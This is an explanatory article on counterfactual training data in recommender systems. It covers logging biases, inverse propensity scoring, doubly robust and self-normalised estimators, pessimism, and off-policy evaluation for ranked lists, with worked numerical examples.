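# Counterfactual training data and proxy objectives in recommender systems

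## What do a recommender's logs record, and what do they leave out?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next video in a feed, a row of films or a list of related articles. Some services ask people to rate what they get. Most large ones rely on behaviour such as clicking, watching, skipping and liking, because it is much more plentiful than ratings. The service logs this behaviour, and engineers train the next version of the recommender on it. The log covers only the items that an earlier recommender chose to show. It records what people did with those items, but not whether they were glad of what they watched, which the engineers would rather know.

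### One request through a video app

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) released *RecFlow*, a dataset of records from every stage of the recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users. When a user opens the feed, the phone sends a request, and the first stage, candidate retrieval, selects about 8,000 videos from a corpus on the order of 100 million. Retrieval can use only a little compute per video, so the usual model computes separate vectors for the user and each video, then fetches the videos whose vectors are closest to the user's. Five more stages cut the 8,000 to 3,000, then 500, 120, 10 and 6, using models that need more compute per video as the candidates get fewer. Ranking models typically predict several responses to each video, and a value formula combines the predictions into one score. A late re-ranking stage also accounts for variety and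 business aims.

This funnel is still the normal design in 2026, though companies have begun to merge the models inside it. ByteDance's *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a single Transformer, the neural-network design behind language models, that handles retrieval, pre-ranking and final ranking while still narrowing the candidates step by step. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents a generative model that replaces the funnel and outputs recommended videos directly. The difference hardly affects the contents of the log, because only a few items reach the screen in either design.

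Six videos now arrive on the phone. On Kuaishou's most common screen one video fills the display and starts by itself, so there is nothing to click, and the main response is how long the person watches before swiping on. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, describe another screen in the same app, with two columns of thumbnails, where the click is the telling signal. The server then writes a row for each video. Simplified, and with invented values, a row in the format of Li and colleagues looks like this:

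| Fields | Values | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| request_id, request_timestamp | 7731, 6 Feb 2024 21:14:08 | the occasion |
| user_id, age, gender, province | 50218, 34, F, Sichuan | the user |
| video_id, author_id, category, duration | 902817, 4410, cooking, 48 s | the item |
| rerank_index | 2 | its place in the re-ranked list |
| realshow | 1 | the video reached the screen |
| playing_time | 19 s | response |
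| like, follow, forward, comment | 0, 0, 0, 0 | response |

Rows like this one become training data, the updated model goes live, and its choices determine what the next rows will contain.

### An answer for one item only

*Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle of recommendation and response in terms also used for medical trials. The *context* x is the information the system has when a request arrives, such as the user, the viewing history and the hour. The *item* a is what the system shows. A *policy* π is a rule, fixed or random, for choosing an item in a given context, and π(a|x) is the probability that it chooses a in context x. The *reward* r(x, a) is the number that training is meant to increase, for instance 1 if the user watched to the end and 0 otherwise. The *logging policy* is the policy that was running when the data were collected,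 and the records of context, item and response are *logged feedback*.

The reward has some value for every item the system could have shown, but the log records it only for the item the system did show. Suppose the policy chose the cooking clip in the table over a clip of a football goal. No row records how long the user would have watched the goal. The goal is a *counterfactual alternative*, an item the system could have shown in that situation but did not. This kind of data is called bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who learns the payout only of the machine she plays.

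A collection of labeled photographs can be used to test any program that identifies pictures, including one written ten years later. If a picture is labeled "cat", a program that answers "dog" is wrong. A recommender's logs can't be used this way to score a new recommender that would have picked the football goal, because they don't record how the user would have responded to it.

Most of the data on user responses is missing. Li and colleagues followed 42,000 users for 37 days, during which those users saw 8.8 million different videos. Another 73 million videos appear in the dataset only as rejected candidates that none of these users saw. These unseen videos make up 89% of the total, and the real share must be higher because the dataset keeps only a sample of the candidates rejected in the early stages. Storing rejected candidates is unusual, and it is useful because it shows what the alternatives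 were, but the dataset still has no user responses to them.

The row also lacks the *propensity*, the probability with which the logging policy showed the item it did. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) includes the propensity in its definition of logged bandit feedback, but companies often do not store it. Calculating it for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and many systems draw an item at random without calculating the probability of that draw.

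### Selection, position and popularity

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), stresses that behaviour data are observational, not experimental. Nobody assigned videos to viewers at random, so the logged responses are not a representative sample of how people would have responded to the full set of videos.

Recommender logs have selection bias, because whether a response is recorded depends on what it would have been. Users cause some of this bias by choosing what to rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 5,400 listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio rated ten songs drawn at random, and compares these ratings with the ones the same people had volunteered earlier. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. Of these listeners,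 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", against 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about, so a missing rating is some evidence of a listener's opinion, though the relationship is not simple. The recommender adds more selection by design, because it shows people what it predicts they will like.

Missing ratings can make the worse of two predictors look better. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) took a table of film ratings with every gap filled in and revealed 5% of it, in a pattern copied from real rating habits. They then tested two predictors that were correct except for one kind of mistake. The first predicted five stars for a batch of films that users would have given one, and the second did so for the same number of films that users would have given four. The first predictor's average error was 0.102 stars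 over the whole table but 0.011 over the revealed ratings. The second's was 0.026 over the whole table but 0.173 over the revealed ratings. The first therefore looked about sixteen times more accurate, because people seldom rate one-star films and so few of its mistakes were among the revealed ratings.

Position bias is the tendency to click whatever is at the top of a list. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, measured it on a live service that suggests related articles to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. The service delivered about half of its ten million recommendations in shuffled lists of six. If readers chose articles purely by relevance, every rank in these lists would have the same click rate. Instead, the top rank's click rate was 0.189% on Sowiport, 53% above the expected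 0.123%, and 1.276% on JabRef, 87% above the expected 0.683%. Relevance also affected clicks, which rose by 29% on average at whichever rank held the most relevant article. Clicks therefore reflect both relevance and position, so a model trained on raw clicks partly learns where the previous recommender placed articles.

Position matters more in a feed that plays one video at a time, because someone who closes the app after two of the six videos never sees the other four. Kuaishou's realshow field records which videos were shown, whereas a log of clicks on a list usually doesn't record whether the user looked as far as row five.

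Popularity bias arises when the items a recommender shows collect data that lead it to keep showing them. Joachims and colleagues imagine a film service whose logging policy favours superhero blockbusters. Its log fills up with superhero films, so new policies that favour them look good when evaluated on that log. A viewer who would accept an Avengers film but much prefer a Swedish horror film keeps getting Avengers films.

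It is harder to establish how strong this loop is in practice, because most of the evidence on its long-run effects comes from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, then simulated users who chose sometimes from the recommendations and sometimes on their own, with regular retraining in between. Demand often became more concentrated on popular items, but the size of the effect varied with the algorithm and between shopping and music. It also depends on how the simulated users choose on their own, when 40% of the options they consider come from the list of overall bestsellers. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) also found in simulations that users' behaviour grew more alike without a matching gain in how well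 the items suited them.

A service can break the loop by showing some items at random. For about two weeks in 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced some recommended videos in Kuaishou's live feed with videos picked at random from a set of 7,583, without telling the users. They did this about 1.2 million times. Because the recommender didn't choose these videos, its selection doesn't bias the responses to them. The same dataset contains far more ordinary recommendations, 322 million, since every random video replaces one the system ranked higher. Even so, *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a three-month study on a large short-video platform, found that deliberately trying out uncertain items gave new and rarely watched videos more exposure, and that the wider choice improved users' long-term experience.

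### What a response means

The responses that a recommender does log raise a separate problem from the missing ones. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work on YouTube Shorts, calls this problem the *measurement gap*, meaning the difference between the behaviour a recommender observes and the preference it is meant to measure.

Raw watch time, for example, favours long videos, because twenty seconds is all of a twenty-second clip but a small part of a three-minute one. Dividing by the video's length favours short videos instead. Neither measure shows what the viewer thought of the video. A long watch may come from enjoyment or inertia, and a short one may mean that the viewer disliked the video or got what they wanted in five seconds. If three people watch the same video to the end, and one then swipes on, another presses like and the third presses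 dislike, their watch times are identical.

Explicit signals such as likes are clearer but scarce, and some people give them far more often than others. In Li and colleagues' Kuaishou records, 38.2 million video showings produced 1.6 million likes (4.3%), 291,000 comments and 107,000 follows. At those rates, the absence of a like is very weak evidence that a viewer disliked the video.

A recommender's logs lack responses to items users never saw, and the responses they do record are an uncertain guide to satisfaction. Solving one problem does not solve the other. *KuaiRec* (2022) is a rare dataset in which nearly every user in a group watched nearly every video in a collection, so hardly any responses are missing. Yet its main signal is still the fraction of the video that the person watched. Conversely, a service could ask viewers after every video whether it had been worth their time, and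 get honest answers, but still not know what they would have thought of the videos it never showed them.

### Testing a new recommender

Both gaps reappear when engineers test whether a new recommender beats the old one. The easy way to check is *offline evaluation*, in which they hide part of the log, train the model on the rest, and see whether it ranks the hidden items near the top. Baidu's *UNIQUE* (2026) uses a common split, with each user's last interaction for testing and the one before it for tuning.

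Two scores are standard. *Hit rate* at K is the share of users whose hidden item appears among the model's top K. *NDCG*, normalised discounted cumulative gain, is also higher when the item ranks nearer the top. Each relevant item at rank k adds 1/log₂(k + 1), and the sum is divided by the sum for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ordering scores 1. With one hidden item, the score is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3, a third at rank 7, and 0 below the cut-off.

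These scores inherit the biases of the log, because a video the user would have loved but never saw counts as a miss. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2018) work through an example with twelve items in *Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation for Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. The log in their example has recorded 75% of the relevant popular items but only 25% of the relevant obscure ones. Three ranked lists have true scores of 0.463, 0.463 and 0.494 on the discounted measure, before normalisation, but score 0.585, 0.340 and 0.390 on the log. The third list is the best, but the first scores higher on the log only because it ranks popular items higher.

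In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used real data to rank 45 models by ordinary offline evaluation and again by much more complete feedback from a smaller group of users. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On the film dataset MovieLens, τ was at most 0.43. On KuaiRec, it was negative under every evaluation design they tried, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the models that looked better offline tended to do worse on the more complete feedback. Part of the reversal may come from quirks of that dataset, such as the lack of a usable time order, but they did not separate the causes. Even so, the result makes small differences between offline scores hard to trust.

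The trusted alternative is the *A/B test*, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old policy or the new one and compares average outcomes. Users in the second group see what the new policy picks, so the company can record their responses to those choices. On a large app, the test can detect very small effects. The *OneRec Technical Report* treats a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant, and reports gains of 0.54% and 1.24% in Kuaishou's two main feeds for its stronger variant. But time spent is still a measure of behaviour, so the test does not narrow the measurement gap.

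A/B tests are also slow and expensive. Joachims and colleagues point out that each idea needs production-quality code and then days or weeks of live traffic, during which some users may get worse service. These drawbacks make it attractive to estimate an A/B test's result from existing logs, by weighting each logged response according to how likely the old and new policies were to show that item.

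## How can a system estimate the value of recommendations it never made?

Pollsters who reach too few young people often give each young respondent extra weight so the sample matches the population. Engineers can reweight a recommender's log the same way. If a new policy would show an item four times as often as the old policy did, each logged response to that item counts four times.

### Reweighting the log

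The *value* of a policy π, written V(π), is the average reward per request when π chooses the items. Engineers want to know it for a *target policy*, a new policy that they might launch, but their data come from the logging policy π₀. The value is

V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x, a) ]

Here E_x stands for the average over the contexts in which requests arrive, and r(x, a) is the average reward for showing item a in context x. The log cannot supply this sum as it stands, because π₀ drew its items and π did not. The remedy is to multiply and divide each term by π₀(a|x):

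V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) · r(x, a) ]

The total is the same as before, but it is now an average over items drawn from π₀, and the log is a sample of such items. The ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) is the *importance weight*. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) estimates the value by averaging the weighted rewards over the n rows of the log:

V̂_IPS(π) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i · π(a_i|x_i) / π₀(a_i|x_i)

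IPS is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the logs π₀ might have produced equals V(π). In context x, the logging policy shows item a with probability π₀(a|x), and the resulting row contributes the reward times the importance weight. The row's expected contribution is therefore Σ_a π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) · r(x, a). The π₀ terms cancel, leaving Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x, a), which averages to V(π) over contexts. Each row therefore has expected value V(π), and so does the mean of the rows, which is the IPS estimate.

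The cancellation works only if π₀(a|x) is above zero wherever π(a|x) is. This condition, called *support*, means the logging policy must have some chance of showing every item the target policy might show. If it never showed some item, the estimate is too low by the reward that item would have contributed, however long the log is. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, note that it is easy to construct cases where missing support guarantees a suboptimal policy, even with unlimited data. A ranking rule with no randomness is the extreme case, and learning from its logs requires other methods.

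Suppose a log has 1,000 impressions of two items, and the target policy would show A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time.

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 160 |

The raw click rate of 120 in 1,000, or 12%, is the logging policy's result. IPS estimates the new policy's rate as (20 + 160)/1,000, or 18%. A direct calculation gives the same result. Users clicked A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time, so a policy that shows A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time would get 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%.

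With two items and no context, the direct calculation is just as easy. In a real log, most pairs of user and item appear once or never, so engineers can't look up a click rate for each pair. IPS avoids this problem because it needs only the propensity of the item in each row, but that propensity has to be right. If the engineers believed that B had a 25% chance of appearing when it had a 20% chance, the weights would be 0.27 and 3.2, and the estimate would drop to 14.9%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that engineers often don't know the logging policy and must estimate it, which biases IPS in this way.

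### When one click moves the estimate by eight points

If the logging policy instead shows B only 1% of the time, B's weight becomes 0.8/0.01 = 80, so each click on B adds 80/1,000, or 8 percentage points, to the estimate. B appears about ten times in the log and gets about two clicks. With no clicks on B, which happens in 14% of such logs, the estimate is about 2%. One click raises it to 10%, and two raise it to 18%. In another 14% of logs, B gets four or more clicks and the estimate is at least 34%.

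IPS is still unbiased here, since these outcomes average to 18%, but the estimate from any single log is nearly useless. Its standard deviation is 11.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the original log and 1.2 for an A/B test that ran the target policy for 1,000 impressions. The new log would need about 21 times as many impressions to give an estimate as precise as the original log's.

According to *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2025), this variance is worst when the two policies differ greatly or there are many items. It is a problem even when the logged items were chosen uniformly at random. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online marketplace Thumbtack that picks one of five push notifications for each user. If the logged messages were chosen uniformly at random from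 K options, a target policy that always picks the same message for a given user matches only about 1/K of the rows, and the rest get a weight of zero. The resulting noise can be far larger than any plausible improvement from the new policy.

They also warn about a mistake in measuring that noise, which is usually done by resampling the log many times and recomputing the estimate each time. The interval should come from the percentiles of those estimates, because a normal interval around their mean can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is.

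### Predicting the missing responses

Instead of reweighting the responses in the log, engineers can train a model r̂(x, a) to predict the reward for any item in any context, and use its predictions for whatever the target policy would show. This is the *direct method*:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) · r̂(x_i, a)

The direct method doesn't divide by a small propensity, so its estimate varies much less from log to log. Its model uses data from similar items and users to predict clicks on a rare item, which makes the prediction more stable but can also make it wrong. Suppose a model trained on far more data about A than B predicts a 12% click rate for B, closer to A's rate, when the true rate is 20%. The direct method then gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 12% = 11.6%.

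Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, attribute the fault to fitting the model without reference to the target policy, so its predictions may be most accurate where they matter least for evaluating that policy. Jeunen, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Policy-Value Learning for Recommendation*, add that a model too simple for the data fits best around the most frequent pairs of context and item, which the logging policy determined. A new policy must choose differently to improve on the old one, so it will rely on predictions where the model fits poorly. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) treats this as a case of *covariate shift*, in which a model's training inputs differ from the inputs it must later handle.

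The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct it. For each row it takes the difference between the real reward and the prediction, and weights that difference as IPS would:

V̂_DR(π) = V̂_DM(π) + (1/n) Σ_i (π(a_i|x_i) / π₀(a_i|x_i)) · (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i))

In the original log, the faulty model predicts 24 clicks from B's 200 impressions, and users made 40. The 16 extra clicks, at a weight of 4, add 64/1,000 or 6.4 points, and 11.6% + 6.4% = 18%. The method is "doubly" robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. Dudík and colleagues prove something more useful, which is that its bias is the average product of the two errors. When both are moderately wrong, the result is less wrong than either:

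| Method | Correct propensities | B's propensity taken as 25% |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| Direct method, predicting 12% for B | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust, same model | 18.0% | 16.7% |

Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets. To imitate a recommender's log, they kept the result for one randomly chosen label per example and hid the rest, then estimated a classifier's error rate from the remaining data. The direct method's bias ranged from 0.063 to 0.281, while the bias of the other two methods never exceeded 0.007. But on the two smallest datasets, with 214 and 336 examples, IPS estimates varied so much that their total error, which reflects both bias and variance, was larger than the direct method's.

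Combining the methods can reduce variance only slightly. In a separate test on visits to a web portal, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was 13.6% lower than that of IPS on average. The variance formula that Dudík and colleagues derive explains why. A reward model can predict how likely a click is, but not whether this particular user will click this time, and the weights still multiply that remaining randomness in full. Even a perfect model removes only about a fifth of the variance that the weights cause for an item with a click probability of 20%, and about a hundredth for an item with a click probability of 1%.

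### Capping and rescaling the weights

A cruder way to control variance is *clipping*, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M. In the log that showed B 1% of the time, a limit of 10 means that a click on B moves the estimate by one point instead of eight. But the estimate now averages 4%, when the true value is 18%. When rewards are never negative, clipping always biases the estimate downwards, and the bias is largest for policies that differ most from the logging policy. As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims set M near the ratio of the largest propensity to the smallest. That ratio is 99 here, so B's weight of 80 would not be clipped.

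*Self-normalisation* uses a fact about the weights that IPS ignores. Their expected value is exactly 1, because Σ_a π₀(a|x) · π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) = Σ_a π(a|x) = 1. If the weights in a particular log average more than 1, the log happens to contain too many of the target policy's favourites. The self-normalised estimator, often shortened to SNIPS, therefore divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

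V̂_SN(π) = Σ_i w_i · r_i / Σ_i w_i

Suppose B happened to appear 15 times instead of the expected 10, and got three clicks. IPS gives 26%. SNIPS divides by the sum of the weights, which is now about 1,400, and gives 18.6%. This corrects for chance variation in how often B appeared, but not in how many of those 15 people clicked. SNIPS has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, shows that these corrections are closely related. His estimator, β-IPS, subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. With β = 0 it is plain IPS, and with any other β it is the doubly robust estimator with a model that predicts the same reward for everything. In policy training, self-normalisation also amounts to a particular choice of β. One can therefore calculate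 the β that minimises the variance without training a reward model.

For the log in which B appeared ten times, self-normalisation, the best β or a perfect reward model would each reduce the standard deviation only from 11.3 points to about 10, so the estimate would still be unreliable.

### Which estimator does best?

Most comparisons rely on simulation, because a real test needs both a log with recorded propensities and a separate record of how the target policy performed. The Open Bandit Dataset has both. It comes from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that ran a random policy and a learned one, so researchers can estimate the learned policy's click rate from the random policy's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate. On the campaign for men's clothing, Gupta reports an average relative error of 12.8% for IPS, 11.4% for doubly robust, 11.1% for SNIPS and 10.8% for β-IPS.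 The last three are too close to rank, since each has a standard deviation of almost four points. In Gupta's simulations, β-IPS had the lowest error throughout, though SNIPS often matched it.

*Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) combines the estimators instead of choosing among them. They all use the same log but make partly different errors, so a weighted average can cancel some of the noise. Jeunen calculates the weights from how the estimates vary together. On the same campaign, the combined estimate had a confidence interval 47% as wide as that of the best single method, doubly robust estimation. Getting an interval that narrow by collecting more data would require a log more than four times as large.

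In Jeunen's simulations, the direct method did best when the log was small and the target policy was far from the logging policy. With about a million rows, its bias had become the larger problem, and its narrow interval missed the true value. Combining it with the other methods then made the combined estimate worse too.

Lee and colleagues use doubly robust estimation as their main method at Thumbtack, where the log is random and the propensities are known. In a simulation where a personalised policy doubled the reward, the method estimated a gain of 104%. They treat offline estimates as a way to discard bad candidates before a live test, and the evidence supports that modest use. With known propensities and plenty of data, the choice among SNIPS, β-IPS and doubly robust matters little compared with how often the log contains the target policy's choices.

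### Ratings that users chose to give

So far the logging policy has decided what the log contains. With ratings, users decide much of it themselves. Schnabel and colleagues apply IPS to this case by taking the propensity P(u, i) to be the probability that user u's rating of item i is in the data. To estimate a predictor's average error over all U users and I items, they divide its error on each known rating by that rating's propensity:

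(1 / (U · I)) Σ_(known u, i) error(u, i) / P(u, i)

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives more weight to a one-star rating that had little chance of appearing, to account for the many one-star ratings that are missing. In the test with the two faulty film-rating predictors, a plain average had ranked them in the wrong order. The IPS estimates, averaged over repeated samples, matched both predictors' true errors.

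They knew the propensities in that test because they had set them. The propensities are unknown in real data, so the paper gives two ways to estimate them. The first assumes the chance of observing a rating depends only on its number of stars, and needs a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items to show how common each number of stars is overall. The second fits a logistic regression to features of the user and the item, and needs no random sample. Even with very poor estimates, weighting was no worse than ignoring the bias, and weighting with good estimates sometimes worked better than weighting with the true propensities.

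The same weights work in training. *Matrix factorisation*, a standard rating model, learns a short vector for each user and each item so that combining the two predicts the rating. Schnabel and colleagues divided each training error by its propensity and changed nothing else. They trained on ratings that users had volunteered and tested on ratings of randomly chosen items. On Yahoo's song ratings, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. On a smaller dataset, for which 290 paid participants browsed a shop of 300 coats and rated some of them, the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093.

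The Yahoo result is much more impressive, but it relied on propensities estimated from 5% of the random ratings. A service that wants the same benefit would have to persuade some users to rate items they did not choose. The coat result, a 9% gain, did not require random ratings to estimate the propensities.

### From scoring a policy to training one

Engineers can also use an estimator that scores policies to train one, by having an algorithm adjust the policy's parameters to make the estimated value as high as possible. This is riskier than scoring a single policy, because the algorithm in effect compares a huge number of policies, and the highest estimate may be badly wrong.

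Swaminathan and Joachims observe that the estimates differ greatly in how far one can trust them. A policy close to π₀ has weights near 1 and a steady estimate, while a policy that favours rarely shown items has a very noisy one. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability every policy under consideration satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √(18 · Var(π) · Q / n) − 15 · M · Q / (n − 1)

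V̂_M is the IPS estimate with weights clipped at M, Var(π) is the variance of the weighted rewards in the log, and Q grows with the variety of policies under consideration and the confidence required. The inequality guarantees a minimum value for each policy, so it makes sense to pick the policy with the best guarantee. *Counterfactual risk minimisation* does this in simplified form, by maximising

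V̂_M(π) − λ · √(Var(π) / n)

where the engineers tune λ on data held back from training. Take the target policy that shows B 80% of the time, with λ = 1 and no clipping. In the original log it scores 18 − 2.5 = 15.5, against 12 − 1 = 11 for staying with the logging policy, so the algorithm switches. In the log with ten impressions of B, a typical estimate is again 18%, but the score is 18 − 11.3 = 6.7. Staying put scores about 9, so the algorithm does not switch.

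The penalty only partly fixes another failure, which Swaminathan and Joachims call *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Adapted to recommendation, their example has 1,000 users and 1,000 videos. Each user has one favourite video, which earns a reward of 2, and every other video earns 1. The logging policy picks videos at random, so every propensity is 1/1,000, and each user in the log appears once. A policy that memorises the log and shows each of these users the same video again gets a weight of 1,000 on every row, so its estimated value is at least 1,000. The true value of any policy is at most 2, and this one's is barely more than 1.

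Subtracting 2 from every reward, so that a favourite earns 0 and anything else −1, doesn't change which policy is best, but it reverses the failure. A policy that avoids every choice in the log gets a weight of zero on every row, so its estimate is 0, which equals the value of the perfect policy. In both versions, the algorithm has learned to manipulate the weights rather than to predict what users like.

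The trick can be detected from the average weight, which is 1,000 or 0 when it should be close to 1. Self-normalisation divides the original estimate by this average, so the memorising policy now gets the average of the logged rewards, about 1. A self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the logged rewards. Ordinary overfitting is still possible, since a policy could copy only the rows that happened to earn a 2, so Swaminathan and Joachims keep the variance penalty. Their self-normalised method consistently beat the conventional one on several classification datasets.

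The same fault may explain an earlier result of Dudík and colleagues. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits on partly hidden data, and one type had a 64% error rate with IPS but 9% with the doubly robust estimator. Their IPS version filled in a loss of zero for every hidden label, so a classifier could get a low estimated loss by avoiding the labels in the log. The doubly robust version filled in a predicted loss instead.

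### Guarding against lucky estimates

Reward models also have a selection problem. If 100 obscure videos each have a true click rate of 10% and ten impressions in the log, there is a 72% chance that at least one got four or more clicks. A system that picks the highest observed click rate would then prefer that video to one with a 20% rate over 10,000 impressions. Jeunen and colleagues call this the *optimiser's curse* and consider it a practical danger in recommendation, where catalogues are large and logs contain little randomness.

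*Pessimism* means judging each option by a cautious estimate of its value. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) sets out the simplest version, in which the system picks the item with the highest r̂(a) − b(a). Here r̂(a) is the item's estimated value, and b(a) is a penalty that shrinks as the item gets more impressions. If the penalty is one over the square root of the number of impressions, the lucky video scores 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08 and the proven one scores 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Counterfactual risk minimisation applies the same idea to whole policies.

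The theoretical case for pessimism is short. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) supposes that the cautious estimate V̂ never exceeds the true value of any policy. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest cautious estimate. Then V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂), because the estimate is cautious, and V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*), because π̂ came out on top. Together these give

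V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π*)

The loss from choosing π̂ is therefore no larger than the estimation error for the best policy. Errors in the estimates for other policies don't affect this bound, so the log needs to cover only what the best policy would show. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the argument from average reward to measures of risk.

The guarantee is of little use if the log contains almost no information about good items. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022), which applies the rule to whole lists, notes that cautious estimates may not help when the underlying estimates are poor everywhere. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) instead picks the item with the highest estimate, without adjusting for uncertainty, on the grounds that this is better for average performance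 across many different problems. If every option is equally uncertain, the two rules choose the same item.

The disagreement is about which risk to protect against. Pessimism makes sense for a company about to deploy one new policy to all its users. But it lowers the estimated value of new and rarely shown videos because they are rarely shown, which strengthens the popularity loop unless the service also deliberately tries out uncertain items. Jeunen and colleagues make the related point that the variance penalty and self-normalisation both keep the learned policy close to the logging policy.

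In very large catalogues, a better estimator may not produce a better policy. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, finds that the main obstacle is the search for the best policy, not the accuracy of the estimates. When a policy spreads its probability over a million items, adjusting the probability of any one item hardly changes the IPS objective, so the algorithm gets little indication of how to improve the policy. Jeunen and colleagues had replaced π(a|x) in the objective with its logarithm, which is much easier to optimise. In Aouali's tests on datasets with up to a million items, objectives of this kind consistently beat more sophisticated estimators.

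## How does this work for long ranked lists and very large catalogues?

The examples so far involved picking one item per request, but most services show a list. Even a catalogue of 1,000 items allows about 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten (1,000 choices for first place, 999 for second and so on down to 991 for tenth). If the logging policy drew lists uniformly at random, each list would have a propensity of about 10⁻³⁰, and a service with a billion requests a day would need about 10²¹ days to show a given list once. If the target policy always showed the same list in a given context, IPS on whole lists would give nearly every row a weight of zero and a matching row a weight of about 10³⁰.

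Even a logging policy closer to the target, with a one-in-ten chance of choosing the target policy's item at each position, would produce the full ten-item list only once in ten billion requests. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) states that large services often use no randomness, because random choices from a huge catalogue are inefficient and risky.

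Ignoring the order of the items leaves about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. The propensity of a set is the total probability of all 3.6 million orders in which the logging policy could have built it. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calculates this total exactly for policies whose next choice depends on which items they have already picked, but not on the order in which they picked them. The propensities are correct but still tiny, so engineers have to assume something about how people respond to lists to get usable weights.

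### Assumptions about how people read a list

The simplest assumption is that the response to an item depends on the item and its position, but not on the other items. The value of a list is then a sum over positions, and each position gets its own weight:

V̂_ind(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k r_ik · π_k(a_ik|x_i) / π₀_k(a_ik|x_i)

Here r_ik is the reward from position k in row i, and π_k(a|x) is the probability that π puts item a in position k. With uniformly random logging, no weight exceeds 1,000, and every item appears in every position about 1,000 times in a million requests. The logging policy still has to show each item in every position where the target policy might put it. The estimate also doesn't account for repetition, so a list of ten near-identical clips of a popular goal would get a very high estimate.

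A weaker assumption is that people read from the top down, so their response to an item may depend on the items above it but not on those below. Under this *cascade* assumption, the weight for position k is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the first k items. Suppose the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to make the logged choice at each of ten positions:

| Assumption | Weight at position 1 | Position 5 | Position 10 |
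|---|---|---|---|
| Positions are independent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| People read from the top down | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| None | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The cascade estimator keeps weights small near the top of the list, where most clicks happen, but has no advantage at the bottom. As with single items, a doubly robust version adds a reward model to reduce variance.

Engineers can also drop the weights and fit a *click model*, which is the direct method applied to lists. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* uses models that give each item an attraction probability θ_a, so a catalogue of 1,000 items needs 1,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10³⁰ possible lists. The position-based model multiplies each item's θ_a by the chance that the user looks at its position, then sums the products to get the expected number of clicks. The cascade model assumes the user stops at the first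 attractive item, so the chance of a click on the list is 1 − Π(1 − θ_a).

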